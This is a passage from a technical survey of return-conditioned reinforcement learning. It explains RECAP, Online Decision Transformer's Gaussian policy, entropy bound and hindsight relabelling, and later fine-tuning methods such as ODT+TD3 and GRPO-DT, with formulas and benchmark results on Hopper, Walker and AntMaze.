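The policy can also go further than the labels alone would take it. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the data and $\ell$ the instruction, Amin and colleagues define the improved policy by

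$$\hat\pi(a \mid o, \ell) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, \ell) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o, \ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, \ell)} \right)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the policy conditioned on an improvement. If an action has a probability of 0.2 without the label and 0.6 with it, setting $\beta = 2$ raises its probability to 0.9. Because the formula needs both probabilities, RECAP trains one network to predict actions with and without the label. *ExToken* (2026) describes RECAP's training objective as a weighted combination of plain cloning and cloning with the label.

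Amin and colleagues chose conditioning over policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly to increase reward, because policy gradients need the probability of each action. Their robot model generates movements by flow matching, a relative of diffusion, and does not readily provide that probability. They also rejected cloning weighted by advantage, because it effectively discards much of the poor data. In their tests, conditioning clearly outperformed a policy gradient method.

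The model learned first from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robots then practised particular tasks, with occasional human corrections, and RECAP retrained both the value function and the policy on the new data. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as many tasks in a given time, and their failure rate roughly halved. One made espresso for 13 hours nonstop. These gains come from practice and human corrections as well as from the labels, so they are not evidence that advantage conditioning would do as well on a fixed dataset.

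## 2022: Online Decision Transformer

Many of the failures described so far occur because the data contain no example of a particular state paired with a particular return. An agent that can act in its environment can collect such examples itself. Suppose a Hopper agent is given a target return of 3,600 but stumbles and earns only 900. The recording of that episode shows which states the agent's mistakes lead to and what its actions earned there, information that the behaviour policy's recordings may lack entirely.

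The new recording contains only the actions the agent took, however, so the agent has to find better ones by trying them. In February 2022, Qinqing Zheng, Amy Zhang and Aditya Grover published *Online Decision Transformer*, a method that pretrains a Decision Transformer on recorded trajectories and then trains it on its own attempts, with nearly the same supervised loss in both phases.

### Why simple fine-tuning fails

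After offline training, methods with a Q-function often get worse when they start to interact with the environment. Zhao, Boney and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, pretrained TD3+BC and then continued training it online. Without the behavior cloning term, performance collapsed immediately on the Hopper medium and medium-expert datasets. They attribute the collapse to the sudden change in the data, which causes large errors in the Q-function and then large changes in the policy. With the cloning term at full strength, the agent was stable but improved very slowly. They therefore adjust the term's strength during training, lowering it while the agent is far below expert level and raising it when returns drop.

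Decision Transformer has no Q-function to go wrong, but it has two other problems. The first is that its policy is deterministic, so it always produces the same action from the same inputs and doesn't explore. The second arises if the program labels the stumbling Hopper episode with the requested return of 3,600 when storing it. The network already predicts every action in the episode exactly, because it produced those actions from those inputs, so the error is zero and it learns nothing. Once later updates have changed the network, training on the episode does harm, because it pairs a target of 3,600 with actions that earn 900.

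### A Gaussian policy

Zheng and colleagues replaced the single predicted action with a normal distribution. For each torque, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded torque $a$:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a) = \frac{(a - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma + \tfrac{1}{2} \log 2\pi$$

The full loss $J(\theta)$ sums this over the torques and averages it over the $K$ steps of the window. If the recorded torque is 0.5 and the mean is 0.4, the loss is −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.05, −0.88 with 0.1 and −0.57 with 0.2. The loss is lowest when the standard deviation matches the size of the error, so the network learns how uncertain its prediction is. If the standard deviation were the same everywhere, only the squared error would matter, and the loss would be equivalent to that of the original Decision Transformer.

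A Gaussian has only one peak, so the method still averages conflicting recorded actions instead of choosing between them.

### A lower bound on randomness

A policy that trains on its own episodes may become less and less random, and then it stops exploring. Zheng and colleagues prevent this with a lower bound on the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a Gaussian torque it equals $\log \sigma + 1.42$, which is negative for small standard deviations. Training solves

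$$\min_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{K}\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big[\pi_\theta(a_k \mid \mathbf{s}, \mathbf{g})\big] \right] \ge \beta$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the action distribution at one step, and $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ are the recent states and returns-to-go. The bound $\beta$ is minus the number of torques, so −3 for Hopper. If the entropy were equal for all three torques and all steps, this would mean a standard deviation of about 0.09 for torques that range from −1 to 1.

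To enforce the bound, the program minimises $J(\theta) - \lambda H$, where $H$ is now the average entropy and $\lambda \ge 0$ is a *dual variable*, a weight adjusted during training. After each network update, the program changes $\lambda$ by one step towards minimising $\lambda (H - \beta)$. If the entropy is −4, below the bound of −3, $\lambda$ rises, which gives entropy more weight in the loss. If the entropy is −2, $\lambda$ falls and may reach zero.

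The idea comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used online algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, extended with an automatic adjustment of this weight. SAC maximises reward, while Online Decision Transformer maximises the likelihood of recorded actions. The bounds differ too. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (2023) writes out SAC's version:

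$$\mathbb{E}\left[ -\log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t) \right] \ge H_0 \quad \text{for every } t$$

A policy with an entropy of −1 at one step and −5 at the next meets a lower bound of −3 on average, but not at every step. In Hopper, these entropies correspond to standard deviations of about 0.17 and 0.05. The average bound therefore lets the policy be precise when the foot lands and experiment more in mid-air. In practice, the two bounds probably differ less than the formulas suggest, because Haarnoja and colleagues tune their weight to match an entropy averaged over the states the agent visits.

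### One round of fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, the program fills a buffer with the offline trajectories that have the highest returns, up to 1,000 for locomotion and 1,500 for AntMaze. The buffer holds whole trajectories because a return-to-go depends on everything that happens up to the end of the episode. The program then repeats three steps:

1. It runs one complete episode, sampling every action from the Gaussian, with a target of twice the expert's return.
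2. It adds the episode to the buffer and deletes the oldest one.
3. It makes 300 gradient updates, each on 256 windows of 20 steps from the buffer, with returns-to-go computed from the rewards the agent actually received.

To pick a window, the program chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to its length, then a random position in it. In Hopper and Walker, an episode ends when the robot falls, so long trajectories usually have high returns, and this sampling favours them. For evaluation, the program uses the mean action, which generally gives a higher return than a sampled one.

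The target return for collecting data is 7,200 for Hopper, 10,000 for Walker and 12,000 for HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah target is twice the 6,000 that Chen and colleagues used, but they described 6,000 as half of expert level, so 12,000 is roughly an expert's return.

If episodes last 1,000 steps, Online Decision Transformer makes 60,000 gradient updates over 200,000 online steps, or 200 episodes. IQL and SAC update after every step, so they make 200,000 updates.

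### Relabelling one trajectory

The third step, which Zheng and colleagues call *hindsight return relabelling*, replaces the requested returns with the achieved ones. In the small three-step environment from earlier, the expert return is 5, so the target is 10. The agent earns rewards of 1, −1 and 3.

| Step | Reward | Return-to-go during the rollout | Return-to-go in training |
|---|---|---|---|
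| 1 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

For training, the program labels each step with the sum of the rewards that actually followed, so the last label equals the last reward. The episode's return was 3 and its target was 10, so every label drops by 7, and the network learns the return that these actions produced.

Improvement then depends on randomness. Suppose a later episode happens to include a better second action and earns 6. The program labels that episode with a return of 6, and the network learns to connect the better action with the higher return. If the target return for the next rollout is again 10, the network has no example with that return, but it will probably act as it would for the highest returns it has seen.

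The technique adapts *hindsight experience replay*, a 2017 method for agents that must reach a goal. As *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes it, the method turns a failed attempt into a successful one by treating the place the agent reached as its goal. These substitute goals are easy early in training and move closer to the real goals as the agent improves. The upside-down reinforcement learning agents of 2019 had also stored each episode with the return it achieved.

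*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that when goals are relabelled, the learner uses a missed goal only as a positive example for another goal, never as evidence that the actions were unsuitable for the original one. Relabelling returns has the same weakness. Nothing in the table marks these actions as a poor response to a request for 10, so the network has to learn this from other trajectories with higher returns.

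### Results after 200,000 steps

Zheng and colleagues compared their method with IQL on eight locomotion datasets, training each method with 10 random seeds. The table shows the normalised scores before and after 200,000 online steps. The last column gives the scores of SAC trained for 200,000 steps without offline data.

| Dataset | Online Decision Transformer | IQL | SAC from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
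| Hopper medium | 66.95 → 97.54 | 63.81 → 66.79 | 66.76 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 86.64 → 88.89 | 92.13 → 96.23 | |
| Walker medium | 72.19 → 76.79 | 79.89 → 80.33 | 34.20 |
| Walker medium-replay | 68.92 → 76.86 | 73.67 → 70.55 | |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.72 → 42.16 | 47.37 → 47.41 | 55.73 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 39.99 → 40.42 | 44.10 → 44.14 | |
| Ant medium | 91.33 → 90.79 | 99.92 → 100.85 | 30.03 |
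| Ant medium-replay | 86.56 → 91.57 | 91.21 → 91.36 | |
| Total | 555.30 → 605.02 | 592.10 → 597.66 | |

Online Decision Transformer gained 49.72 points in total across the eight datasets, about nine times IQL's gain of 5.56. But IQL started 36.80 points ahead, so Online Decision Transformer's final total is only 7.36 points higher, or less than one point per dataset. Hopper medium accounts for 62% of Online Decision Transformer's gain, and without that dataset IQL would finish 23 points ahead. IQL also has the higher final score on five of the eight datasets.

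The gains are also measured against offline scores from models pretrained for 100,000 updates, but fine-tuning starts from models pretrained for only 5,000 to 10,000. Zheng and colleagues used fewer updates because they found that pretraining until convergence might hurt exploration. Fine-tuning also continues to train the model on the best offline trajectories in the buffer, so part of the improvement may come from that selection rather than from new experience.

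The HalfCheetah score hardly changed with fine-tuning. SAC reached 55.73 there from scratch, so 200,000 steps are enough to find better behaviour than the data contain. The buffer may be part of the problem. HalfCheetah's episodes last about 1,000 steps, so the medium dataset of a million steps contains only about 1,000 episodes. Choosing the best 1,000 therefore keeps everything, and the 200 new episodes replace only a fifth of the buffer. Zhao and colleagues removed 95% of the offline data before fine-tuning TD3+BC, and found that keeping all of it hurt performance. HalfCheetah also cannot fall over, whereas in Hopper and Walker an agent can earn much more just by staying upright longer, and small random changes are more likely to achieve that.

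In AntMaze, Zheng and colleagues used only the smallest maze, where the robot needs less stitching than in the larger ones. On the standard dataset, fine-tuning raised Online Decision Transformer's success rate from 53.1% to 88.5% and IQL's from 87.1% to 89.5%. On the diverse dataset, IQL fell from 64.4% to 56.8%. The main results list Online Decision Transformer at 50.20% before fine-tuning and 56.00% after, a gain of 5.80, but the printed gain is 7.99. That would fit a final score of 58.19, which a second table in the paper gives for the same settings. Over the two datasets, IQL's total of 146.3 is higher than Online Decision Transformer's if the lower final score is used (144.5), but not if the higher one is used (146.7).

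### Which parts matter

Zheng and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time, mostly on Hopper. When a small model used a deterministic policy trained with squared error, its return began to fall after about 600,000 online steps. A larger deterministic model improved at first but soon got worse and fluctuated. The Gaussian policy was stable and had higher returns at both sizes. Without relabelling, the return on Hopper medium quickly levelled off well below that of the full method.

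The target return for new episodes matters less, within limits. Setting it to the expert's return instead of twice that amount lowered the locomotion total from 605.02 to 590.78, below IQL's 597.66. The higher target did better on six of the eight datasets, all but the two for HalfCheetah. On Hopper, returns fell slightly and became more variable when the target exceeded twice the expert's return.

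Zheng and colleagues tried a target return that rises as the agent improves, setting it to a fixed percentile of the returns in the buffer. This keeps the target close to returns the agent has already achieved, but it did worse than a constant 7,200, and lower percentiles did worse than higher ones. One reason may be that lower targets produce shorter episodes in Hopper, so the agent collects fewer steps in the same number of rollouts.

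Filling the buffer with the best offline trajectories was only slightly better than filling it with random ones.

### The target stops mattering

Zheng and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, the Hopper model's return rose with the requested return until the request reached about 0.85 on their normalised scale, then levelled off. After fine-tuning, it levelled off at a request of about 0.1, so asking for a poor return produced almost the same behaviour as asking for an excellent one. Only extremely high targets made a difference, lowering the return slightly and making it more variable.

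The training objective explains this. New episodes contain actions that the policy chose for the high target $\mathbf{g}_{\text{online}}$, but the labels contain the achieved returns $\mathbf{g}_{\text{real}}$. If training converges and the buffer contains only such episodes, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \mathbf{s}, \mathbf{g}_{\text{online}})} \left[ -\log \pi_\theta(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{s}, \mathbf{g}_{\text{real}}) \right]$$

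The policy thus learns to respond to every achieved return as it does to the one return requested. Suppose a fine-tuned Hopper agent is always given a target return of 7,200 and earns between 3,000 and 3,500, depending on small random differences. Episodes labelled 3,000 and 3,500 then contain nearly the same behaviour, so the return is of little use in predicting actions. Examples of how to earn 1,000 are also scarce, since the buffer started with the best trajectories. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model, which covered a wide range of policies after pretraining, may be concentrating on a single one.

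The fine-tuned model is in effect a good policy whose actions depend little on the target return, so users can no longer set it to get a particular level of performance.

### Which kinds of shift remain

Fine-tuning trains the policy on the states it reaches through its own errors, because these states enter the buffer. It corrects the returns attached to them, but it finds a better action only if random variation produces one. The training data change gradually, because each round replaces one trajectory out of up to 1,000.

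Online Decision Transformer requests a return of 7,200 in Hopper, which is more than any agent earns there. It relabels each new episode with the return actually achieved, so every rollout uses a target outside the training data. The method still works because a Decision Transformer's response levels off for such targets. This also helps with unusual combinations of state and target. After a slow start, the remaining target is still far too high for the state, but this matters less as the policy stops responding to the target.

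Online training does not remove luck from the return labels either. In the earlier choice between a sure 0.9 and a gamble, an agent conditioned on a return of 1 gambles. Relabelling then gives nine gambles in ten a return of 0 and one in ten a return of 1. Every example with a return of 1 still contains the gamble, so a policy that fits the data exactly will gamble again when conditioned on 1, however long it trains.

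Zheng and colleagues' analysis of the later stages of training assumes that their algorithm converges, but they did not prove this. In their experiments, the dual variable settled between 0 and 1, even when they started it at values from 1 to 100. On Hopper medium, it fell to zero, with the loss and entropy both near −3.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) provided part of the missing theory in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*. They treat Online Decision Transformer, upside-down reinforcement learning and goal-conditioned supervised learning as versions of one procedure: act on a command, record what the agent achieved, fit the policy to those records and repeat. They prove that this procedure reaches an optimal policy if the environment is deterministic. With regularisation, it gets close to optimal if the environment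 is close enough to deterministic. In more random environments, the policy may not improve every round or ever become optimal, and a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can cause a jump in how often the agent achieves its command.

The proofs cover an idealised Online Decision Transformer, assuming finitely many states and actions, unlimited samples, no replay buffer and no neural network error. This version mixes the policy with uniformly random actions instead of using an entropy bound. The proofs show that the supervised approach can work in principle where outcomes are predictable, but they do not guarantee that a transformer trained on 200 Hopper episodes will converge.

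### Later versions that keep the supervised loss

Much of the later work adds reinforcement learning gradients. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists balancing these gradients with supervised relabelling as the open issue for online Decision Transformers. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) reports that relabelling suits supervised losses but conflicts with importance sampling. Other work keeps the likelihood loss and changes other parts of the method.

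*Mental Accounts for Actions* (Aref and Mandayam, 2025) added a simple memory of how well actions have worked. The method sorts continuous actions into a few groups and keeps a score $A$ for each. At every step, all scores shrink by 5%, and the chosen group's score then rises by 0.8 times a centred reward. These scores slightly raise or lower the transformer's attention to past actions. On Hopper medium, the average return during training rose by 7%, from 1,255 to 1,344. On Walker medium-replay it doubled, from 82 to 167, but both returns are far below an expert's, which is about 5,000. The test covered two datasets, three seeds and ten online rounds, which is too little to tell whether the memory would help a fully fine-tuned agent.

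*OnDeFog* (Yotsufuji, Nishihara and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of shift, in which the agent loses some observations to sensor or communication failures while it is acting. During training, the method replaces randomly chosen states and returns-to-go with the last available ones and gives the network the number of steps since the last real observation. The rest follows Online Decision Transformer, including relabelling, 300 updates per round and a target of twice the optimal return.

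Yotsufuji and colleagues tested agents with between 0% and 90% of frames missing. The original Online Decision Transformer got worse quickly as more frames went missing, while OnDeFog declined gradually. With few missing frames, OnDeFog was about as good as the original or slightly worse. Comparing OnDeFog with DeFog, the offline method it extends, is more informative about fine-tuning. OnDeFog matched or beat DeFog on the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker, but did worse on HalfCheetah. On the medium data, it was generally slightly worse than DeFog except on Hopper. They suggest that the agent failed to find trajectories better than the recorded ones, so its new episodes lowered the quality of the buffer.

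They attribute the HalfCheetah result to a larger action space, but HalfCheetah and Walker both have six motors. The result and the nearly unchanged HalfCheetah scores of 2022 suggest that random variation around the current policy explores too little on this robot.

Fine-tuning by relabelling need not make a policy ignore its conditioning input. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) condition a robot policy on how well it should perform a task, such as how fast or how smoothly. They sort successful demonstrations into four equally large groups by quality and train the policy to imitate each group when given that group's label. The robot then practises with the label for the best group. The method keeps the robot's successful attempts, measures their quality, sorts old and new trajectories into four groups again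 and trains a new policy from scratch.

Because the groups are always equal in size, the best label covers about a quarter of the data in every round, and a request for it never falls outside the data. The standard for this label rises as better attempts accumulate. The original demonstrations stay in the dataset, so the policy still has examples of slower and rougher behaviour.

On Square, a simulated assembly task, the first policy took an average of 194 steps with the best label and 308 with the worst. The order of the four labels stayed the same in every round, although the robot practised only with the best one. By the last round, the policy succeeded in 82% of attempts with the best label and took about 120 steps.

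Kang and colleagues also tested whether the gains came from retraining or from making more attempts. They collected 1,800 attempts from the first policy without retraining it, and compared them with six rounds of 300 attempts with retraining between rounds. None of the first policy's successful attempts was as smooth as the median attempt in the last round. This is good evidence that repeated relabelling and supervised learning can go beyond the initial data. But the method assumes a reliable test of success and a formula for quality. Adding failed attempts as low-quality examples also made the policy worse.

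## 2024 to 2026: reinforcement learning gradients in fine-tuning

Online Decision Transformer improves when random variation produces a better action. Its loss contains no information about which change to an action would raise the return, so a model that starts from poor data has little guidance on how to improve. Since 2024, researchers have supplied this information with reinforcement learning gradients, which change the network's weights in the direction that should increase reward. The first such method gave these gradients a small weight alongside the supervised loss. By January 2026, another had dropped both the supervised loss and hindsight return relabelling from fine-tuning.

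### What the supervised loss learns

In *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) argued that supervised training gives the model the wrong derivative. A return-conditioned model learns $\partial a / \partial g$, how the action $a$ changes when the requested return $g$ changes. To improve, an agent needs $\partial g / \partial a$, how the return changes when the action changes. The difference matters little with good data, because a high target makes the model reproduce a good recorded action, but this fails if the data contain no good actions.

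They illustrate this with a problem that lasts one step. The agent picks a number $a$ between −1 and 1 and receives

$$r(a) = \begin{cases} (a+1)^2 & \text{if } a \le 0 \\ 1 - 2a & \text{if } a > 0 \end{cases}$$

The best action is 0, with a reward of 1. The reward falls to 0 at $a = -1$ and to −1 at $a = 1$, and the recorded actions all lie close to these two ends.

In such data, returns near 0 go with actions near −1, and returns near −1 go with actions near 1. A straight line through the two groups is $a = -1 - 2g$. If the user asks for a return of 1, the line gives $a = -3$, which the program would clip to −1. The trend in the data therefore leads away from the best action. Relabelled online episodes add examples near −1, but their returns differ by only a few hundredths, so the network has very little to learn a new trend from. For example, an action of −0.95 earns 0.0025 and one of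 −0.85 earns 0.0225.

A Q-function predicts the reward from the action, so its slope gives the direction of improvement. At $a = -0.95$ the slope is $2(a+1) = 0.1$, small but positive. If the Q-function were exact and each update moved the action by half the slope, four updates would move the action from −0.95 to −0.9, −0.8, −0.6 and then −0.2.

A learned Q-function is inexact, and its estimates for actions between the two groups of data are guesses. An online agent can correct them by trying those actions, which an offline learner cannot do. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, Online Decision Transformer found the best action only with an added Q-function gradient.

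Running more episodes doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. Yotsufuji and colleagues ran 1,500 online episodes with the supervised loss, compared with about 200 in the 2022 experiments, and the result on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data was still worse than with offline training alone.

### A small dose of TD3

For the full method, Yan and colleagues took their gradients from TD3, an algorithm that trains two Q-functions and uses the lower of their estimates in its training targets, which reduces overestimation. If $L_{\text{sup}}$ is the supervised loss on relabelled trajectories, the combined loss has the form

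$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[ Q\big(s_t, \pi_\theta(s_t, g_t)\big) \right], \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

The second term lowers the loss when the policy picks actions with a higher estimated value. TD3+BC has a similar loss, but its policy has no return input and no memory.

Even with a weight of 0.1, the effect accumulates over repeated rounds of training. In the earlier one-step problem, with squared error as the supervised loss, an exact Q-function and a recorded action of −0.95, the loss is lowest at about −0.944. If the agent then takes that action, trains on it and repeats the process, each round increases the action's distance from −1 by a ninth, so the action reaches 0 after about 29 rounds. The supervised term limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not where it can end up. In practice the buffer also contains older actions, which slow the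 process down.

Yan and colleagues found that adding TD3 gradients to Online Decision Transformer (ODT) helped most after pretraining on low-reward data. Junkai Luo and Yinglun Zhu later saw the same pattern when they ran both methods for more iterations as baselines for *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*. After pretraining on random data, ODT reached a normalised score of 30.4 on Hopper and 10.9 on Walker, while ODT+TD3 reached 83.3 and 83.0. On Hopper's medium data, which already contains reasonable hopping, ODT reached 98.0 and ODT+TD3 reached 101.5.

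The differences were largest on the Adroit hand tasks. On the nail-hammering task, after pretraining on human demonstrations, the supervised method scored 0.9 and ODT+TD3 scored 120.9. These results fit the diagnosis well, since the supervised loss is nearly useless unless the data contains good behaviour, in which case it is nearly sufficient.

### Does a distant target force failure?

Yan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a high target hurts fine-tuning. They use the 2022 bound on how far a return-conditioned policy falls short of its target. The bound grows as the return coverage $\alpha_g$, the probability of the requested return under the behaviour policy, shrinks. ($\alpha_g$ is not the weight $\alpha$ in the loss.) High targets have low coverage, so the bound grows with the target, and Yan and colleagues infer that performance falls.

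Chebyshev's inequality, a general result about probabilities, gives an idea of the size of the effect. If recorded returns have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then for a target $g$ above the mean

$$\alpha_g \le \frac{\sigma^2}{(g - m)^2}$$

Online Decision Transformer requests twice an expert's return, or about 200 on the normalised scale. Hopper's medium data have a mean return of 44.3 and a standard deviation of 12.3, so the factor $1/\alpha_g$ in the bound, the inverse of the coverage, is at least 160. The random data have a mean and standard deviation of 1.2, so the factor is at least about 29,000. These are only minimum values, so they do not show how much the two factors differ, although their order fits the experimental results.

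The inference is incomplete, however, because a higher upper bound on the shortfall allows worse performance but doesn't imply it. The shortfall also grows with the target even when performance stays the same. An agent that earns 3,000 falls 600 short of a target of 3,600 and 4,200 short of a target of 7,200. Proving that performance drops would require showing that the shortfall grows faster than the target.

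Yan and colleagues argue that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the shortfall is about as large as the bound allows. This rules out a much better guarantee that holds for all environments. But the result is about the worst case, and it doesn't establish that Hopper or Walker is such a case.

The experiments and the argument about derivatives support adding reinforcement learning gradients better than the bound does. In a deterministic simulator, the bound guarantees no shortfall for any target with positive coverage. No agent earns 7,200 in Hopper, so the actual coverage of that target is zero and the bound does not apply. When the 2022 team raised the target of their pretrained Hopper model above the returns in its data, the model's return levelled off instead of falling.

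### Relabelling and importance ratios

ODT+TD3 still relies mainly on the supervised loss. Yan and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that needs no Q-function, but it performed poorly, which they linked to its probability ratios. Luo and Zhu traced the problem to hindsight return relabelling.

PPO is a policy gradient method. It raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage $A$ and lowers the probability of the others. To use the same action for several updates, PPO has to correct for the fact that the policy has changed since the agent chose it, which it does with an *importance ratio*:

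$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g)}, \qquad \text{objective} = \min\big( wA,\; \text{clip}(w, 1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A \big)$$

The clip function limits $w$ to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good action stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by 20%, which prevents the policy from moving too far based on old data.

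The ratio's denominator has to be the probability with which the agent chose the action. In Hopper, the agent chose it with a target of 7,200. If it then earned 3,000, relabelling changes $g$ to 3,000 in both the numerator and the denominator, so the denominator becomes the action's probability under a target the agent wasn't given.

Suppose the policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and samples a torque of 0.5. An update then raises the mean torque by 0.02 for both targets.

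| | Target of 7,200, as used when acting | Relabelled return of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before the update | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Mean after the update | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Probability density of 0.5 before | 2.42 | 0.0013 |
| Probability density of 0.5 after | 2.90 | 0.0029 |
| Importance ratio | 1.20 | 2.18 |

If the torque worked well, the correct ratio is just within the clipping limit, so the action still contributes to the gradient. The relabelled ratio is far above the limit, so clipping removes the action's contribution. If the torque worked badly, clipping does not apply, and the relabelled ratio gives the action almost twice the weight it should have. If the mean had fallen by 0.02 instead, the correct ratio would have been 0.80 and the relabelled ratio 0.44. The relabelled ratio changes so much because a torque of 0.5 is four standard deviations from the policy's mean when the policy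 is conditioned on a return of 3,000.

Luo and Zhu compared training with and without relabelling on two tasks. On Hopper, performance with relabelling improved somewhat early on and then collapsed. On the Adroit door task, the model trained with relabelling learned nothing. Without relabelling, the ratios and the learning were much more stable.

This is consistent with the 2022 result that fine-tuning stalls without relabelling, because the two findings concern different losses. The supervised loss treats each training example as a record of what followed an action, so the label must be the achieved return. If the agent chose its torques in response to a target of 7,200 but achieved a return of 3,000, the correct label is 3,000. An importance ratio needs a record of how the agent chose the action, so relabelling the target from 7,200 to 3,000 makes the ratio wrong.

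In ODT+TD3, the Q-function learns from states, actions and rewards, without a target return, and the policy loss evaluates the action that the current policy would choose. The method can therefore keep relabelling trajectories with the returns they achieved. However, the TD3 gradient then improves the policy's actions at achieved returns such as 3,000, while the agent acts with a target return of 7,200, so the improvement has to carry over from one input to the other.

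### GRPO-DT: several short attempts from one state

Removing relabelling allowed Luo and Zhu to adapt group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method developed for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, scores them, and uses their average score as the baseline, replacing the value network that PPO normally needs to estimate how good a typical answer would be.

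A direct translation to control would compare whole episodes and give every action in an episode the same credit. On Ant's medium data, a model trained in this way did not learn. A Hopper episode can contain 1,000 actions, and the total says little about any one of them. GRPO-DT, their adaptation for Decision Transformers, therefore compares short stretches of behaviour that start from the same state. One iteration on Hopper works as follows:

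1. The agent runs a complete episode with a target of 7,200 and adds it to a buffer of 32 episodes.
2. The program draws 16 episodes from the buffer and picks four *reset points* in each. A reset point consists of a state and the running target at that step.
3. It puts the simulator back into each of these states eight times. Each time, the agent samples 15 actions from its policy and then continues for 400 steps with the policy's mean action.
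4. It scores each attempt by its discounted reward over all 415 steps and compares it with the other seven from the same point.

The advantage is the score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With four attempts that earn 10, 12, 14 and 8, the mean is 11, the standard deviation is 2.24 and the advantages are −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 and −1.34. The policy update uses only the 15 sampled steps. The 400 further steps are used to measure where those 15 led, and the discount factor of 0.995 gives the last one about an eighth of the first step's weight. In a deterministic simulator, the mean actions add no randomness, so any difference between the eight scores comes from the 15 sampled actions.

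In Luo and Zhu's tests, longer sampled stretches made training unstable, and very short ones also did worse, probably because the attempts were too similar to compare. With too few evaluation steps, training became unstable or collapsed. Starting the attempts in a group from different states also hurt, since the group's mean is then no longer a good guide to what to expect from any one of them.

The second change concerns the importance ratio. Standard GRPO computes one ratio per token, whereas GRPO-DT multiplies the ratios of all 15 steps:

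$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid s_k, g_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid s_k, g_k)}$$

where $\tau$ is the sampled stretch and $(s_k, g_k)$ the reset point. The advantage belongs to the stretch as a whole, so it makes sense for the ratio to do so too. This also makes clipping much stricter. If every action in a stretch has become 2% more probable, the ratio is $1.02^{15}$, or about 1.35, and clipping at 1.2 stops the update, although none of the steps would have reached the limit alone.

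*Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a 2025 method by Chujie Zheng and colleagues for language models, uses the geometric mean of the factors in such a product, which would be 1.02 here. Luo and Zhu got better results without the mean. They suggest that strict clipping quickly removes stretches that no longer reflect the current policy. Their buffer holds up to 2,048 stretches, or four iterations' worth, so some are several updates old.

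GRPO-DT resets more often at points where the policy is uncertain. If $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the action distribution at step $h$, averaged over the torques, the program picks that step with probability proportional to $e^{\sigma_h^2}$. Luo and Zhu report faster learning than with random reset points. The effect on which steps are picked is mild unless the variances are large. For example, a step with a standard deviation of 0.5 is only about 27% more likely to be picked than one with 0.1. The method also keeps the lower bound on entropy from Online Decision Transformer and adds a penalty for moving far from a recent copy of the policy.

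Comparing attempts from the same state also helps with luck, which relabelling cannot remove. Suppose a policy chooses between a certain reward of 0.9 and a gamble that gives 1 a tenth of the time. The gamble gets a high advantage when it wins and a low one when it loses, so over many samples the updates move the policy towards the certain reward, which has the higher average. A Q-function averages over luck in a similar way. The experiments do not test this, because the physics in these tasks is deterministic.

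### PPO-DT, and a version without resets

PPO-DT is a more conventional adaptation. It runs eight complete episodes per iteration, or 16 in some Adroit tasks, without resetting to intermediate states. A separate value network $V$ estimates what the agent can expect from each state, and the advantage at step $h$ adds up how far the following rewards exceeded those expectations:

$$\hat A_h = \sum_{\ell \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^\ell \big( r_{h+\ell} + \gamma V(s_{h+\ell+1}) - V(s_{h+\ell}) \big)$$

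With Luo and Zhu's settings, $\gamma\lambda$ is about 0.94, so a temporal-difference error ten steps later counts for a little more than half as much as one at the current step. The probability ratios apply to single steps because the advantages do, and the return targets are the ones the agent used when it acted.

Resetting to an arbitrary state is easy in a simulator but usually impossible on a real robot. For settings without such resets, Luo and Zhu propose a version of GRPO-DT that samples several actions in a recorded state and scores them with a Q-function, trained as in TD3, instead of running them. This removes the need for most of the interaction but relies on learned value estimates, which GRPO-DT otherwise avoids. They tested this version on only one dataset, Ant medium-replay. It still performed well, but they had to lower the learning rate by a factor of five to keep training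 stable.

### Scores

The table gives average normalised scores from Luo and Zhu's experiments, with three training runs per dataset. The random and medium rows cover Hopper, Walker and Ant, and the medium row includes medium-replay. The AntMaze row covers only the smallest maze.

| Data | Before fine-tuning | IQL | ODT | ODT+TD3 | PPO-DT | GRPO-DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
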